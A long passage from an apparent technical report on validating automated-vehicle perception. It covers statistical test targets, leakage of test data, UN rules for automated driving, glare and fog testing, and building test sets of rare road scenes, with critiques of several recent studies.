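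The third row reduces the required test driving the most. Unintended braking doesn't always cause a collision, because often no car is close behind, and when one is, its driver may stop in time. Multiplying the probability that a car is close behind by the probability that its driver doesn't stop in time gives the 1 in 20. ISO's simplest version assumes that every unintended braking causes a collision, which here would require about 12 million km of test driving without an event. Using the 1 in 20 divides that distance by 20.

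The last row converts a distance into a figure that a team can test directly. The team could check that figure at about 1,200 different signs, if none produced a false vehicle, but this would not test any other cause of false vehicles.

Each reduction in testing depends on an estimate that could be wrong. If 1 in 5 unintended brakings caused a collision, the tolerable rate would be one per 800,000 km, and the 600,000 km test would be four times too short. The 1 in 100 figure depends on the tracker and the planner, so a software update could change it even if the detector stayed the same. Betschinske and colleagues see this as a serious limitation when developers reuse figures from an earlier system, because there is no established method for adjusting them. Statistical uncertainty also accumulates. If two estimates each have a 2.5% chance of being too optimistic, the developer can claim only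 95% confidence in the combined result.

Misses need their own target. A developer can derive it the same way, starting from how often a pedestrian is in the car's path and how often a miss would lead to a collision. The same software version, with the same settings, has to meet both targets. Otherwise a team could meet the limit on false vehicles by setting the detector to report so few vehicles that it misses real ones.

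Some newer systems have no separate detector that such a target could apply to. In October 2026, Japan proposed that UN regulators examine "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to driving decisions, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Japan was concerned that little of the decision process is visible and that the cause of an accident is hard to find. If such a system produces no list of objects, nobody can count false detections, and the developer has to rely on targets for the whole vehicle.

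### Fixing the marks and guarding the test data

The team should record its targets, with a date, before it sees any results. Suppose the car brakes for no reason after 400,000 km of a planned 600,000 km. Under the test that Betschinske and colleagues describe, the system has failed. The developer may have to modify it, and then has to start a new test from zero. Dismissing the event as untypical, or driving on until the average looks acceptable, would give an unsafe system an extra chance to pass by luck. A plan can allow for one or two events if it sets a longer distance from the start.

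The test data also have to be new to the system. In an example from ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles, a developer gets this wrong by putting one video frame in the training set and the next, almost identical frame in the test set (cited in Patel and Jung, 2026, *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*). To avoid this, the team should assign each whole recording to one set or the other. It is safer still if the training and test recordings come from different places, because some driving models performed much worse on unfamiliar streets in the study by Poh and colleagues.

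People can also leak test data. If developers look at the images their network got wrong and retrain it on similar ones, the next score on the same test will overstate the improvement. A separate group should therefore hold the final test set and report only the results the developers need. Once the developers have seen a case in detail, it belongs with the training material, and the testers need a similar new case to replace it.

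### Whether a target met in one condition holds in another

A detector may meet its target on the whole test set but miss it in the rain. Patel and Jung tested how well a target carries over to different conditions, using lidar car detectors. Each detector was a group of four separately trained neural networks, and it reported a car only if at least three of them detected one. A detection's uncertainty rose as the networks' position estimates diverged or as their confidence that the car existed fell. The software discarded any detection whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold.

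The target was a limit on the average share of wrong detections per frame, counting only detections that the software kept. The researchers chose a threshold that met the limit in one condition, then applied it unchanged in another. They compared near objects with far ones, clear weather with rain, and KITTI with nuScenes, two public collections of driving recordings, each with its own detector. For each change, they asked whether the data showed that the target still held, showed that it didn't, or was inconclusive. Before computing any results, they set limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, along with looser limits of 5% and 10% for exploration.

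When the researchers treated every frame as independent evidence, 168 of 240 outcomes were conclusive. At the 1% limit, a threshold based on position failed consistently when they moved it from the nuScenes detector to the KITTI one, and some changes of distance also caused failures. Rain caused failures only at the looser limits. In one case, a threshold chosen for the 10% limit let through 9% wrong detections in clear weather and 17% in rain. A standard measure of how well uncertainty separates right from wrong detections did not reveal this increase, and even rose slightly from 0.844 to 0.856 (1 is perfect).

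Some of the passes were nearly worthless. Wherever a transferred threshold met the 1% limit, it kept at most 29% of the correct detections. A detector that discards every detection would also meet the target, because no wrong ones would remain. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target, a minimum share of real cars whose detections must reach the planner.

However, frames from the same 20-second recording show much the same cars, so they are not independent. When the researchers counted whole recordings instead, only 5 of the 240 outcomes were definite, and all five were passes at the 10% limit. At the 1% limit, they would have needed, for each condition, at least 299 independent recordings to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it, with no errors. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, 24 of which show rain in daylight.

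The count by recordings is the one to trust, so the study doesn't prove that rain makes a detector fail the target. The rainy recordings also came from different places with different traffic, and the nuScenes detector found only about 40% of the marked cars, so a commercial system might behave differently. There is stronger evidence that two widely used datasets are too small to show that a strict target holds in any of these conditions. A developer can calculate the minimum number of recordings before sending out any cars, and can record rain more often than it normally occurs. If the detector then fails the target in rain, the developer could set a separate threshold for rain, which requires a reliable way to detect rain, or exclude rain from the ODD.

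### What the UN regulations require

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) summarises both. The regulations cover systems at Level 3 and above, which do all of the driving within their operational design domain (ODD). They don't cover driver-assistance systems that need constant supervision, such as Tesla's FSD.

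A manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the product's life. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, supported by evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. The benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver". Simulations and other test environments must meet credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. A simulated rainstorm is useful evidence about a perception system only if it causes about the same errors as a real one.

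A safety case links claims to evidence through arguments. In the braking example, the main claim is that the car brakes unintentionally at most once per 200,000 km. It rests on narrower claims, each with its own test results, such as the claim that the detector reports at most one false vehicle per 400 signs. The argument has to explain why these results together establish the main claim, which gives a reviewer specific points to challenge. For example, if all 1,200 signs were on dry roads and the ODD includes rain, the argument lacks evidence for rain.

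Two other documents support this approach. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, also centres on a safety case. It lists the topics that the case must address but sets no numerical level of performance. ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for AI components. Developers must be able to trace each safety requirement to the data that support it, and must reapprove a changed system before releasing it. Abbaspour and colleagues show how hard it is to write such requirements well. In their illustrative list for the motorway feature, the software must judge correctly at least 99% of the time whether the car is inside its ODD, and be wrong no more than once in ten hours. A requirement like this has to define what counts as one error, because if each of the software's five judgements a second counts, 99% would permit 1,800 errors in those ten hours.

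The legal force of the UN rules varies. Regulation No. 185 belongs to a treaty under which authorities approve a vehicle type before it goes on sale, as in the EU and Japan. The United States, Canada and China belong to a separate agreement and must write the global regulation into their own law before it binds anyone. On 30 July 2026, a United Nations notice (2026) still described No. 185 as a draft, which governments could decline to apply.

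### The dispute over numerical pass marks

These regulations set few numerical thresholds for perception systems. Japan's representative said when presenting the drafts in March 2026 that they rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). For draft guidance that spring, the European Commission proposed that manufacturers justify the number of scenarios in which they test a system's fallback, and removed a reference to statistical methods for judging whether the sample is large enough, according to summaries by GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

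In comments on the draft, Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, objected that a comparison with a hypothetical careful driver is insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it. It also warned that, without independent review, the manufacturer alone would decide whether its vehicle is safe enough. In its survey of 2,130 American adults, 79% supported a "vision test" to check that automated vehicles detect people, vehicles and objects as well as a human driver would.

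The usual reply is that manufacturers may design their systems to pass a fixed test. A company that knew the 16 cases in the grid above could tune its system to them and ignore the other 1,008 combinations. A single set of tests would also be a poor fit for both a slow shuttle bus and a motorway lorry. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (2026), which represents licensing authorities, supported the draft's preference for performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones.

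This is a good argument against publishing the test cases, but it doesn't justify leaving out the numbers. A regulator could require every manufacturer to state its own targets, show how it derived them and meet them on cases that an independent assessor chooses. A limit of one false vehicle per 400 signs is hard to game if the manufacturer doesn't know which signs the assessor will use. The draft guidance already allows part of this, since assessors may run their own confirmatory tests inside the ODD, at its edge or beyond it. The objection is more serious in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator mostly steps in after release.

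Some of the missing detail may still be added. China has said its national rules will add more specific provisions to the UN text, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). In September 2026 Britain listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that the text gives assessors no specific way to check. The UN forum may adopt the guidance document in March 2027.

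## Testing glare, fog and extreme contrast

Almost any test matrix for a road vehicle should include low sun and fog, as Tesla's crashes in poor visibility show. "High contrast" is an ambiguous entry in such a matrix. It could mean a very wide range of brightness across the scene, which makes detection harder, or an object that stands out clearly from its background, which makes detection easier. For example, a scene with a pale lorry in front of a low sun has a very wide range of brightness, but the lorry barely stands out from its background.

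### Dynamic range and object contrast

Engineers call the range of brightness in a scene its dynamic range and usually give it in decibels (dB):

dynamic range = 20 log₁₀(Lmax / Lmin)

Here Lmax and Lmin are the luminances of the brightest and darkest parts, in candelas per square metre (cd/m²). *ISETHDR* (Liu, Shah and Wandell, 2024) reports that headlamps and street lights at night can be about 100,000 times brighter than the dark areas near them. The logarithm of 100,000 is 5, so such a scene has a dynamic range of about 100 dB. A standard 12-bit camera, which records 4,096 levels of brightness, covers at most 72 dB, so a single exposure loses detail in the lamps, the dark areas or both.

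A common measure of the contrast between an object and its background is Michelson contrast, the difference between their luminances divided by their sum. A pale object at 5,000 cd/m² against a background of 4,000 cd/m² has a contrast of 1,000 / 9,000 = 0.11. If sunlight scatters in the lens or on a dirty windscreen and adds 20,000 cd/m² of stray light to both, the contrast falls to 1,000 / 49,000 = 0.02.

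The difference is still 1,000 cd/m², so software could in principle subtract the stray light. But the number of photons that arrive varies randomly by about the square root of the average. At the same exposure, the stray light makes this noise about 2.3 times as large. If the stray light also overexposes both areas, software cannot recover the difference at all.

Fog lowers contrast in another way. It scatters away part of the light from the object and adds light of its own, so the camera receives

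I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

where J is the object's luminance without fog, A is the luminance of the fog, β is its density and d is the distance. Suppose visibility is 150 metres, meaning that 5% of a beam of light travels that far without scattering. At 75 metres, t is then 0.22. If the fog has a luminance of 6,000 cd/m², the same object and background appear at about 5,780 and 5,550 cd/m². Their contrast is again 0.02, but this time the difference has shrunk as well, to about 220 cd/m². The effect of glare depends heavily on where the light source is in the picture, whereas the effect of fog depends on how far away the object is. A fog test therefore has to vary distance, and a glare test has to vary position.

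A sensible test sequence moves from the most controlled conditions to the most realistic. The team measures the camera on a bench, simulates how light from a scene becomes sensor output, degrades recorded images in graded steps, and finally repeats selected cases on a track.

### Measuring the camera on a bench

Carmakers and their suppliers long had no common way to measure image quality. In a white paper, the engineering and standards body IEEE (2018) explained that existing standards for phone and industrial cameras did not fit car cameras, which have to cope with fisheye lenses, extreme temperatures and a high dynamic range. The standard that followed, IEEE 2020-2024, appeared in March 2025. It gives test methods for seven properties: flare, geometric calibration, noise, dynamic range, sharpness, flicker and contrast (Imatest, *IEEE 2020-2024 standard*).

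A tester can measure flare by pointing a bright lamp at the camera and recording how much light reaches parts of the image that should be dark. Contrast transfer accuracy is the probability that the contrast in the image falls within a set tolerance of the contrast in the scene. With a tolerance of 10%, a scene contrast of 0.11 has to appear as 0.10 to 0.12. In the glare example it would appear as about 0.02, so the camera would fail even if it added no noise.

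The tester repeats this measurement at many levels of brightness and contrast to map where the camera works. A car camera needs such a map because it often combines several exposures into one image. According to Image Engineering's *Contrast Transfer Accuracy (CTA)*, the signal-to-noise ratio can drop from good to critically low at brightness levels where one exposure takes over from another. A test at only a few brightness levels could miss that drop. Image Engineering sells a test rig that produces 216 intensities across 120 dB.

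Many LED lamps flicker too quickly for people to notice, but a camera can capture them while they are off because it uses short exposures in bright scenes. If a traffic light is on for 2 milliseconds in every 10 and the camera's exposure lasts 1 millisecond, the light is off for the whole exposure in 70% of frames. In those frames, the detector receives an image of a traffic light with no lamp lit.

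Bench results can predict some of a neural network's errors. In *Evaluation of image quality metrics designed for DRI tasks with automotive cameras*, Klein, Eleftheriou and colleagues (2023) simulated a camera and had a network read about 7,000 images of number plates at different levels of brightness and contrast. When the character strokes were four or eight pixels wide, contrast transfer accuracy (then called contrast detection probability) correlated at above 0.8 with the share of plates the network read correctly. The correlation was weaker when the strokes were two pixels wide and the image was noisy. The measure uses plain grey patches, so it doesn't measure blur or object size. A separate resolution test, which used patterns of different sizes, tracked the smallest characters the network could read.

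A bench test can therefore compare two cameras or reject one that loses too much contrast, but it cannot establish that a detector will find a distant pedestrian. Klein and colleagues tested only an easier task, reading characters whose position the software already knew. Temperature strongly affects noise and dynamic range, so Image Engineering's *Automotive Camera Testing* offers tests from −40 °C to +120 °C. Its brightest lamp reaches 1 million cd/m², but the disc of a high sun is more than a thousand times brighter. A camera alone on a bench also has no windscreen in front of it, and IEEE (2025) has a follow-up project that will address how installation in a vehicle affects these measurements.

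### Simulating light, lens and sensor

A simulation lets testers add pedestrians and oncoming headlamps to a scene while controlling the light. Painting a flare onto an ordinary photograph doesn't give the right amount of stray light, because the camera has clipped the headlamp to white and the photograph doesn't show how bright it was.

Liu and colleagues calculated four versions of each of 2,000 road scenes, one lit by the sky, one by headlights, one by street lights and one by other lamps. Because light from separate sources adds up, a tester can turn day into night by changing how much each version contributes to the combined image, without recalculating the scene. A lens model then spreads the light according to the shape of the aperture and the dust and scratches on the glass. Finally, a sensor model converts the light at each pixel into a voltage and a digital value, including the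 noise.

The researchers compared simulated night images with phone photographs taken at several exposure times, and the flare spread over similar areas in both. As the exposure rose from 5 to 40 milliseconds, a cyclist and a motorcyclist became easier to see, but at the longest exposure, flare from the headlights behind them covered much of both. A camera setting that helps on a dark road can therefore hide a person in front of a lamp, so the test should include both situations.

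They also simulated a sensor with two light detectors in each pixel, one of them 100 times less sensitive than the other. In a tunnel scene it kept detail both inside the tunnel and in the bright exit, and in the headlight scene it made the motorcyclist easier to see. But across the whole dataset, the detection score for cars stayed at 0.39 and the score for people rose only from 0.224 to 0.244. The gain may be larger in scenes like those two, but Liu and colleagues report no separate detection score for them, so the only evidence is that the pictures are clearer.

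The simulation leaves out reflections between the lens surfaces. Each typically carries less than a ten-thousandth of the light. But if a headlamp is 100,000 times brighter than the road, a ten-thousandth of its light is still ten times as bright as the road, before allowing for how widely the reflection spreads. The scenes are static, so they can't show how the camera adjusts its exposure over time.

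Driving simulators add motion but usually simplify the lighting. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used the CARLA simulator to test five general-purpose detectors as a car approached a stop sign at 30 mph. They required the average of the five confidence scores to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance, and to remain at least that high afterward. A sustained score matters because a planner might stop braking if the sign seems to disappear.

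In their first set of 972 scenarios, the researchers combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction. Of the weather and light settings, fog and low light degraded performance most. But obstruction alone could delay recognition, even in clear weather. With a parked ambulance hiding part of the sign, confidence was near zero at the stopping distance of about 26 metres and passed 0.75 only at about 13 metres. In rain at night, with the same ambulance, confidence rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55 as the car got closer, and passed 0.75 at about 12.5 metres.

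The study provides less evidence about glare than it appears to. The lowest sun position in the first set was 10 degrees below the horizon, which produces darkness. The one case the researchers describe as severe glare used the same sun angle and a sign with altered colours and texture. Average confidence for that sign at the stopping distance was also about 0.40 in clear daylight, so the lighting may have had little additional effect.

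The rain results are also too lenient, because the study used the stopping distance for dry asphalt in every simulated test. By its own formula, with a reaction time of one second, a car at 30 mph needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and about 51 metres on wet. A system that recognised the sign at 30 metres in the rain would therefore have passed, although the car could not have stopped in time.

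### Degrading recorded images

Testers can add the same glare or fog to thousands of recorded images of real roads and traffic. Most such tests degrade the whole image, which makes a drop in the score hard to interpret. The cause could be generally poor image quality or the loss of one pedestrian.

Guo and Song (2026) separated the two in *Hidden Hazards*. They took 691 scenes from nuScenes, recorded on 80 drives in Singapore and Boston. Each scene had a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist close to the car's path and at most 35 metres ahead. They tested three end-to-end driving models. The main one, AutoVLA, receives four frames spanning 1.5 seconds from each of three cameras and plans the next 5 seconds.

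The researchers added glare, dirt on the lens, fog, rain, or tunnel-exit overexposure to the camera images. They placed glare and dirt either over the hazard or at the same height on the far side of the image. Some degradations affected all four frames, and others only the latest one. A plan counted as a collision if it overlapped a road user's recorded position at the same moment. The table gives AutoVLA's results on the 688 scenes the researchers could compare, with severity rated from 1 to 5.

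| Condition | Collision rate | Scenes that newly collide | Scenes that no longer collide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 16.1% | – | – |
| Clean images, second run | 16.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Glare over the hazard, severity 3 | 19.9% | 34 | 8 |
| Glare elsewhere, severity 3 | 15.7% | 20 | 23 |
| Glare over the hazard, severity 5 | 20.9% | 44 | 11 |
| Same, latest frame only | 16.6% | 28 | 25 |
| Dirt over the hazard | 20.9% | 39 | 6 |
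| Dirt elsewhere | 16.9% | 19 | 14 |
| Tunnel exit, latest frame only | 16.6% | 27 | 24 |
| Fog | 20.2% | 42 | 14 |
| Rain | 16.6% | 30 | 27 |

The clean collision rate is high because the model follows one plan for 5 seconds without updating it. In almost all of those collisions, it drove further than the human driver had, usually towards a stationary car, and half of the first contacts came 4.5 seconds or more into the plan. A real car would replan many times before then, so only the differences between conditions are informative.

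Glare of the same severity raised the collision rate by 3.8 points when it covered the hazard and not at all when it was elsewhere. The model did not slow down when the hazard was hidden. In 92% of the scenes where the car collided only because dirt covered the hazard, its planned path was longer than with clean images, by an average of 5.4 metres.

Because AutoVLA's output varies slightly from run to run, the researchers ran the clean scenes twice, and only five scenes changed outcome. The last two columns show that glare away from the hazard changed the outcome in 43 scenes, which contradicts Guo and Song's conclusion that it leaves the plan unchanged. The average barely moved because new collisions and avoided ones nearly cancelled out. The same is true of severe glare in only the latest frame, which caused 28 new collisions. Testers should examine those scenes individually instead of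 treating the condition as harmless.

The other models behaved differently. Impromptu-VLA, which plans only 3 seconds ahead, had no collisions in its 134 test scenes. Qwen-Drive's collision rate was 2.4% without glare or dirt. When either covered the hazard, the model slowed down and its collision rate did not rise significantly. The rate rose by 2.8 points when the glare was away from the hazard, but that glare was also milder (severity 3 rather than 5), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of placement. Slowing down did not protect Qwen-Drive at night. On about 1,000 real night scenes, its collision rate was 9.0 points higher with artificial dirt over the hazard than with the same dirt elsewhere. For AutoVLA, the difference was 4.4 points.

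In daytime scenes, fog caused the largest increase, 8.7 points for Qwen-Drive. This result is provisional because fog did not significantly raise either model's rate on 599 further scenes from day, night and rain. The simulated fog also thickened with height in the picture instead of with measured distance, so the upper half of a nearby lorry could get too much fog.

Guo and Song also tried a repair that replaces a badly degraded frame with the last clean one, which in their tests was at least two seconds old. When dirt obscured the hazard, the repair cut AutoVLA's collision rate from 21.0% to 16.0% on 600 scenes. But an old frame cannot show a pedestrian who stepped out after it was taken, so a fair test needs to include hazards that first appear after the view is lost.

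Recorded images are also limited when the light changes quickly. A camera responds by changing its exposure, but a recording contains only the exposure that the original camera chose. *Reproducible Evaluation of Camera Auto-Exposure Methods in the Field* (Gamache, Fortin and colleagues, 2025) reports that brightness at a tunnel exit can change by more than 120 dB within a second. The researchers recorded each scene at six exposure times, from 1 to 32 milliseconds, and calculated what the image would look like at any exposure time in between, with an error below 1.78%. They built this to test how robots find their position, but a team testing a detector could record tunnel exits in the same way.

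### Setting limits for each driving task

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) argue in *When and How Severely* that how much image degradation a driving system must tolerate should depend on what the car is doing. They tested Alpamayo R1, a driving model from their employer, NVIDIA, on 1,996 recorded clips. The model outputs a path and a written reason for it. They ran each clip once with clean images and once under each of eight perturbations: four levels of random noise, two levels of fog, a darker image and a brighter one.

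The researchers tested noise at strengths (σ) of 10, 30, 50 and 70, where σ is the standard deviation of the random values added to the pixels. They defined the noise limit as the highest of these levels at which the average error in the path stayed within 15% of its value without noise. The last column covers all eight perturbations. It gives the share of runs with a changed written reason in which the change in the path fell in the two largest of six size bands.

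| Driving task | Clips | Noise limit (95% interval) | Large changes of path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging around an obstacle | 7 | 30 (30–70) | 13.6% |
| Keeping in lane | 213 | 50 (10–70) | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 (30–70) | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 (30–70) | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 (50–70) | 6.8% |
| Obeying a stop signal | 302 | 70 (50–70) | 11.8% |
| Crossing an intersection | 344 | 70 (50–70) | 8.8% |

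The limit for all tasks together was 50. The limits for the separate tasks appear to differ, but every interval includes both 50 and 70, so a single limit could also fit the data. The result for nudging is based on seven clips.

The last column gives a better reason to separate the tasks. The model tolerated more noise at stop signals than in lane keeping, but its errors there were about four times as likely to be large. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that a traffic light is easy to see through noise but a mistake about it turns "stop" into "go", whereas errors in lane keeping grow gradually. A limit on the average error could therefore allow a few very dangerous decisions at traffic lights. The team should set a separate limit on such decisions, measured by collisions or failures to stop where possible, because a large change of path is not always dangerous.

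### Varying severity, placement and timing separately

A test report that lists only "glare, severity 5" omits the glare's placement and timing, which both helped determine the outcome in Guo and Song's experiment. A team could test three severities, two placements and two timings in every combination, which makes 12 degraded runs for each scene. Two clean runs would show how much the result varies without any degradation. Guo and Song did not test every combination. For example, they did not place their most severe glare away from the hazard, so their results cannot show whether strong glare does harm wherever it falls.

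The team should also test hazards that first appear when the view is already bad. In the sudden-onset tests, three earlier frames still showed the road clearly, and the model could use them. At a real tunnel exit, the bright opening may hide a stopped car from the moment the exit comes into view. The team can also use each of these cases to test whether the system alerts the driver, which is separate from whether it detects the hazard.

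### Repeating selected cases on a track

The severity scales in these experiments have no fixed relation to real conditions, so nobody can convert "severity 3" into a sun angle or σ = 50 into a level of darkness. On a track, the team can measure the actual light and visibility while the real camera, windscreen and exposure control work together. The track test should repeat some cases that the system passed in simulation as well as those it failed. If the team retests only the failures, it won't find out whether the simulated glare was too weak.

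Vassilev and colleagues drove a real car twice towards a stop sign partly hidden by a person. At 10 mph, the average confidence stayed high from about 28 to 12 metres, then fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres before recovering. At 25 mph, it was near zero until the car was within its stopping distance of 19 metres. All five detectors missed the sign at the same time, so agreement between models is not evidence that they are right. The runs support the simulated finding that obstruction delays detection, but they were not designed to test the simulated results for fog or darkness.

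For glare, the team needs a road that points towards the sun and a record of the sun's height and direction for each run. At a latitude of 50 degrees around the equinox, the low sun rises or sinks by nearly 10 degrees an hour, so it stays between 5 and 10 degrees up for about half an hour. For a tunnel exit, the main measurement is how long the camera takes to recover. At 90 km/h, a car travels 25 metres for every second that the image stays overexposed, so the team should test with the target vehicle at several distances beyond the exit.

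Natural fog changes from minute to minute, so two runs at the same distance may not be comparable. If an instrument beside the track records the visibility, the team can compare runs by the ratio of distance to visibility. A target at 75 metres in 150-metre visibility loses the same share of its light as one at 50 metres in 100-metre visibility. The team should still run both, because the nearer target fills more pixels and the detector may find it more easily.

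## Assembling a test set of rare objects and scenes

Testers can add glare or fog to almost any recording, but they have to find or create examples of rare objects and scenes, such as a donkey on the road or a collapsed road surface. They can search recorded data for them, stage them with props, edit them into real images or build whole scenes in a simulator.

| Method | Main cost | Realism | Typical fault |
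|---|---|---|---|
| Mining recordings | Miles of driving, hours of review | Real event, real sensors | The search overlooks cases it cannot recognise |
| Staging with props | Track time and setup for every scene | Artificial event, real sensors | A few props and places recur throughout the set |
| Editing real images | Low per image, plus review | Artificial hazard, real background | Wrong scale, lighting or position, and traces of the edit |
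| Full simulation | Building scenes, computing power | Artificial throughout | Models respond differently to simulated images |

### Mining recorded driving

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe how the robotaxi company Waymo mined its driving logs for a public dataset of 4,021 clips, each 20 seconds long. They defined categories such as construction zones, cyclists and debris, and wrote criteria for most of them. One criterion for cyclists was a rider losing control nearby. Automatic filters, which combined fixed rules with an AI model that can interpret images, picked out candidates, and people then removed the ordinary scenes. The researchers measured the yield on one large batch of recordings:

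| Stage | Miles | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| All recordings | 6,391,012 | 100% |
| Kept by the filters | 6,888 | 0.1% |
| Kept after human review | about 2,070 | 0.03% |

At this rate, one mile of useful material takes about 3,100 miles of driving. A car travelling at 25 mph covers 0.14 miles in 20 seconds, so each 20-second clip of a rare scene of any kind takes about 430 miles. If only one in a thousand of these clips shows the hazard that the team wants, each example takes about 430,000 miles, and 300 examples take about 129 million.

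The 0.03% figure counts only the scenes that Xu and colleagues' search found, though they treat it as the frequency of such scenes in daily driving. Their filters relied on labels that Waymo's software generated automatically, including the objects it detected. If the software missed a piece of debris, a filter for debris would probably miss that recording too. Mining can therefore leave out the cases a perception test needs most. To estimate how many, a team can have people watch a random sample of the rejected recordings. It can also search for signs that don't depend on the detector, such as a human driver braking hard.

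For *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) had people look for 90 rare classes in every one of 423,798 images from 11 existing driving datasets, without automatic filters. The work lasted eight months and took over 7,000 hours, or more than a minute per image. Each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 images with public labels. Donkeys appear in only nine, according to Mostipak's count in *The Long Tail of Autonomous Driving*, a blog post from a company that sells software for searching such data.

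Embacher and colleagues used these labels to measure how well automatic search works. They gave each method a description or five example pictures of a class and had it rank the test images. The best method, NARADIO, searched from a text description and reached a mean average precision of 14%, where 100% would mean that every relevant image ranked above every irrelevant one. If 50 images show a certain object, NARADIO's top 50 results would contain about nine of them. The best method using example pictures reached only 8%. Some errors were easy to understand, such as returning dirty windscreens in a search for fog.

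Automatic search can still save time if people check the results, but a set built this way favours objects that are easy to recognise. Pre-selection also distorts how often objects appear. In CODA, an earlier collection of unusual road scenes, rare classes are often about ten times as common as in SearchAD. This helps testers find failures, but the score on such a set, like the score on a test grid, doesn't estimate the failure rate on the road.

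### Staging, editing and simulation

Staging a scene lets the tester control what appears and where. Lost and Found, for example, contains recordings of objects placed on real roads, taken from an approaching car. Embacher and colleagues count 2,239 images in that set, but many show the same object on the same approach, so the number of independent cases is much smaller. A test track can use a dummy on a moving platform to stage a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck, a scene Mostipak argues nobody will stage, although the dummy may not look or move quite like a person. The stronger objection to staging is that a team can stage only the hazards it has thought of.

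Editing photographs is much cheaper and keeps the real street. Older methods cut an object out of one photograph and paste it into another, which often gives it the wrong scale, perspective or lighting, according to *ClimaOoD* (2025). Image generators blend the object in better but may still put it somewhere physically impossible. Editing's great advantage is that it produces a pair of images, one with the hazard and one without, so the tester can see how the hazard changed the system's output.

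Other road users can react to the tested car in a simulator, but not in a real or edited recording. Algorithms can also search a simulator for failures automatically. But Xu and colleagues called the amount of computation needed for realistic sensor simulation "prohibitive", and a simulator that uses less computation may produce images on which a model fails for reasons that wouldn't arise on a real road. A sensible way to combine the four methods is to collect rare cases from the fleet's recordings, stage the most dangerous ones, and use editing and simulation for variations. Some real cases should overlap with the artificial ones so that the team can check whether the results agree.

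### How current models handle rare scenes

KITScenes LongTail is a set of 1,000 nine-second scenes of real driving, recorded in south-western Germany over two years. It includes accidents, road closures, construction zones, bad weather and high-speed overtaking. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) used the set's 400 test scenes to examine ten models that write out their reasoning before planning a path for the next five seconds.

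The planning score runs from 0 to 10 and depends on which prepared reference path the plan most resembles. A plan earns up to 10 if it is close to the expert's path, 7 if it makes the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed, 4 if it makes a reasonable manoeuvre but ignores the navigation instruction, and 0 if it leads to a crash. A plan that resembles none of the references gets 3.5 before any deduction for discomfort.

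The researchers also checked whether the steering and acceleration each model described matched its planned path. They compared both actions in two parts of the path, for four comparisons per scene. Finally, they fed the described actions into a simple mathematical model of a car and scored the resulting path. The table shows seven of the ten models.

| Model | Planning score | Scenes where all four actions match | Score when the car follows the described actions |
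|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 14% | 4.69 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 16% | 4.30 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 4.40 | 44% | 4.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.05 | 39% | 4.10 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 3.65 | 50% | 4.01 |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 29% | 3.90 |
| Molmo2-ER | 2.15 | 3% | 3.49 |

A model's written description might call for slowing down and steering left around a closed lane, while its planned path goes straight on at the same speed. Requiring all four actions to match is strict, and when actions were counted individually, 50% to 77% matched. For eight of the ten models, following the description gave a better score than the model's own path, though for GPT-5.6 Luna the gain was smaller than the variation between runs. The exceptions were the two Alpamayo models, which were the best planners. Removing the reasoning from four of the models barely changed their scores, so the reasoning text seems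 to have had little influence on the path.

A model may describe a hazard correctly without steering the car around it, so testers have to score the path as well as the description. Wagner and colleagues conclude that models with reasoning handle rare scenes better than those without. This holds for most of the driving models they compared, but AutoVLA, which uses reasoning, scored lower than two of the three models without it.

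*ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses edited images to isolate the effect of a hazard. It starts with 850 scenes from nuScenes and 21 kinds of hazard, such as a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstacle or a hole in the road. An AI model judged which hazards would fit which scenes, an image editor inserted them, and an AI review rejected poor edits. This left 3,181 pairs of original and edited images. People checked 168 of the approved edits and accepted 163.

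The researchers ran seven planning models on both versions of each scene with the same navigation command and settings. With the hazard present, every model planned a path through the hazard region in at least 78% of cases, and DrivoR was worst at 92%. On a second score, a plan gets zero if it enters the region and otherwise gets the percentage of the required clearance that the car keeps, up to 100%. ST-P3 did best with an average of 21%, and DrivoR scored 5%. When they avoided the region, ST-P3 usually kept enough distance, while OmniDrive kept little more than half the required clearance on average.

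These are poor results, but the percentages need a baseline. Luo and colleagues put many of the hazards where the car was already heading, and they don't report how often the original plan crossed the same region. If it did so in 98% of cases, a rate of 78% would mean the model had responded in some scenes. But the hazard moved the planned positions by only 1.3 to 2.2 metres on average. By comparison, a car braking at 4 m/s² from 20 mph is about 6 metres behind where it would otherwise have been, averaged over three seconds.

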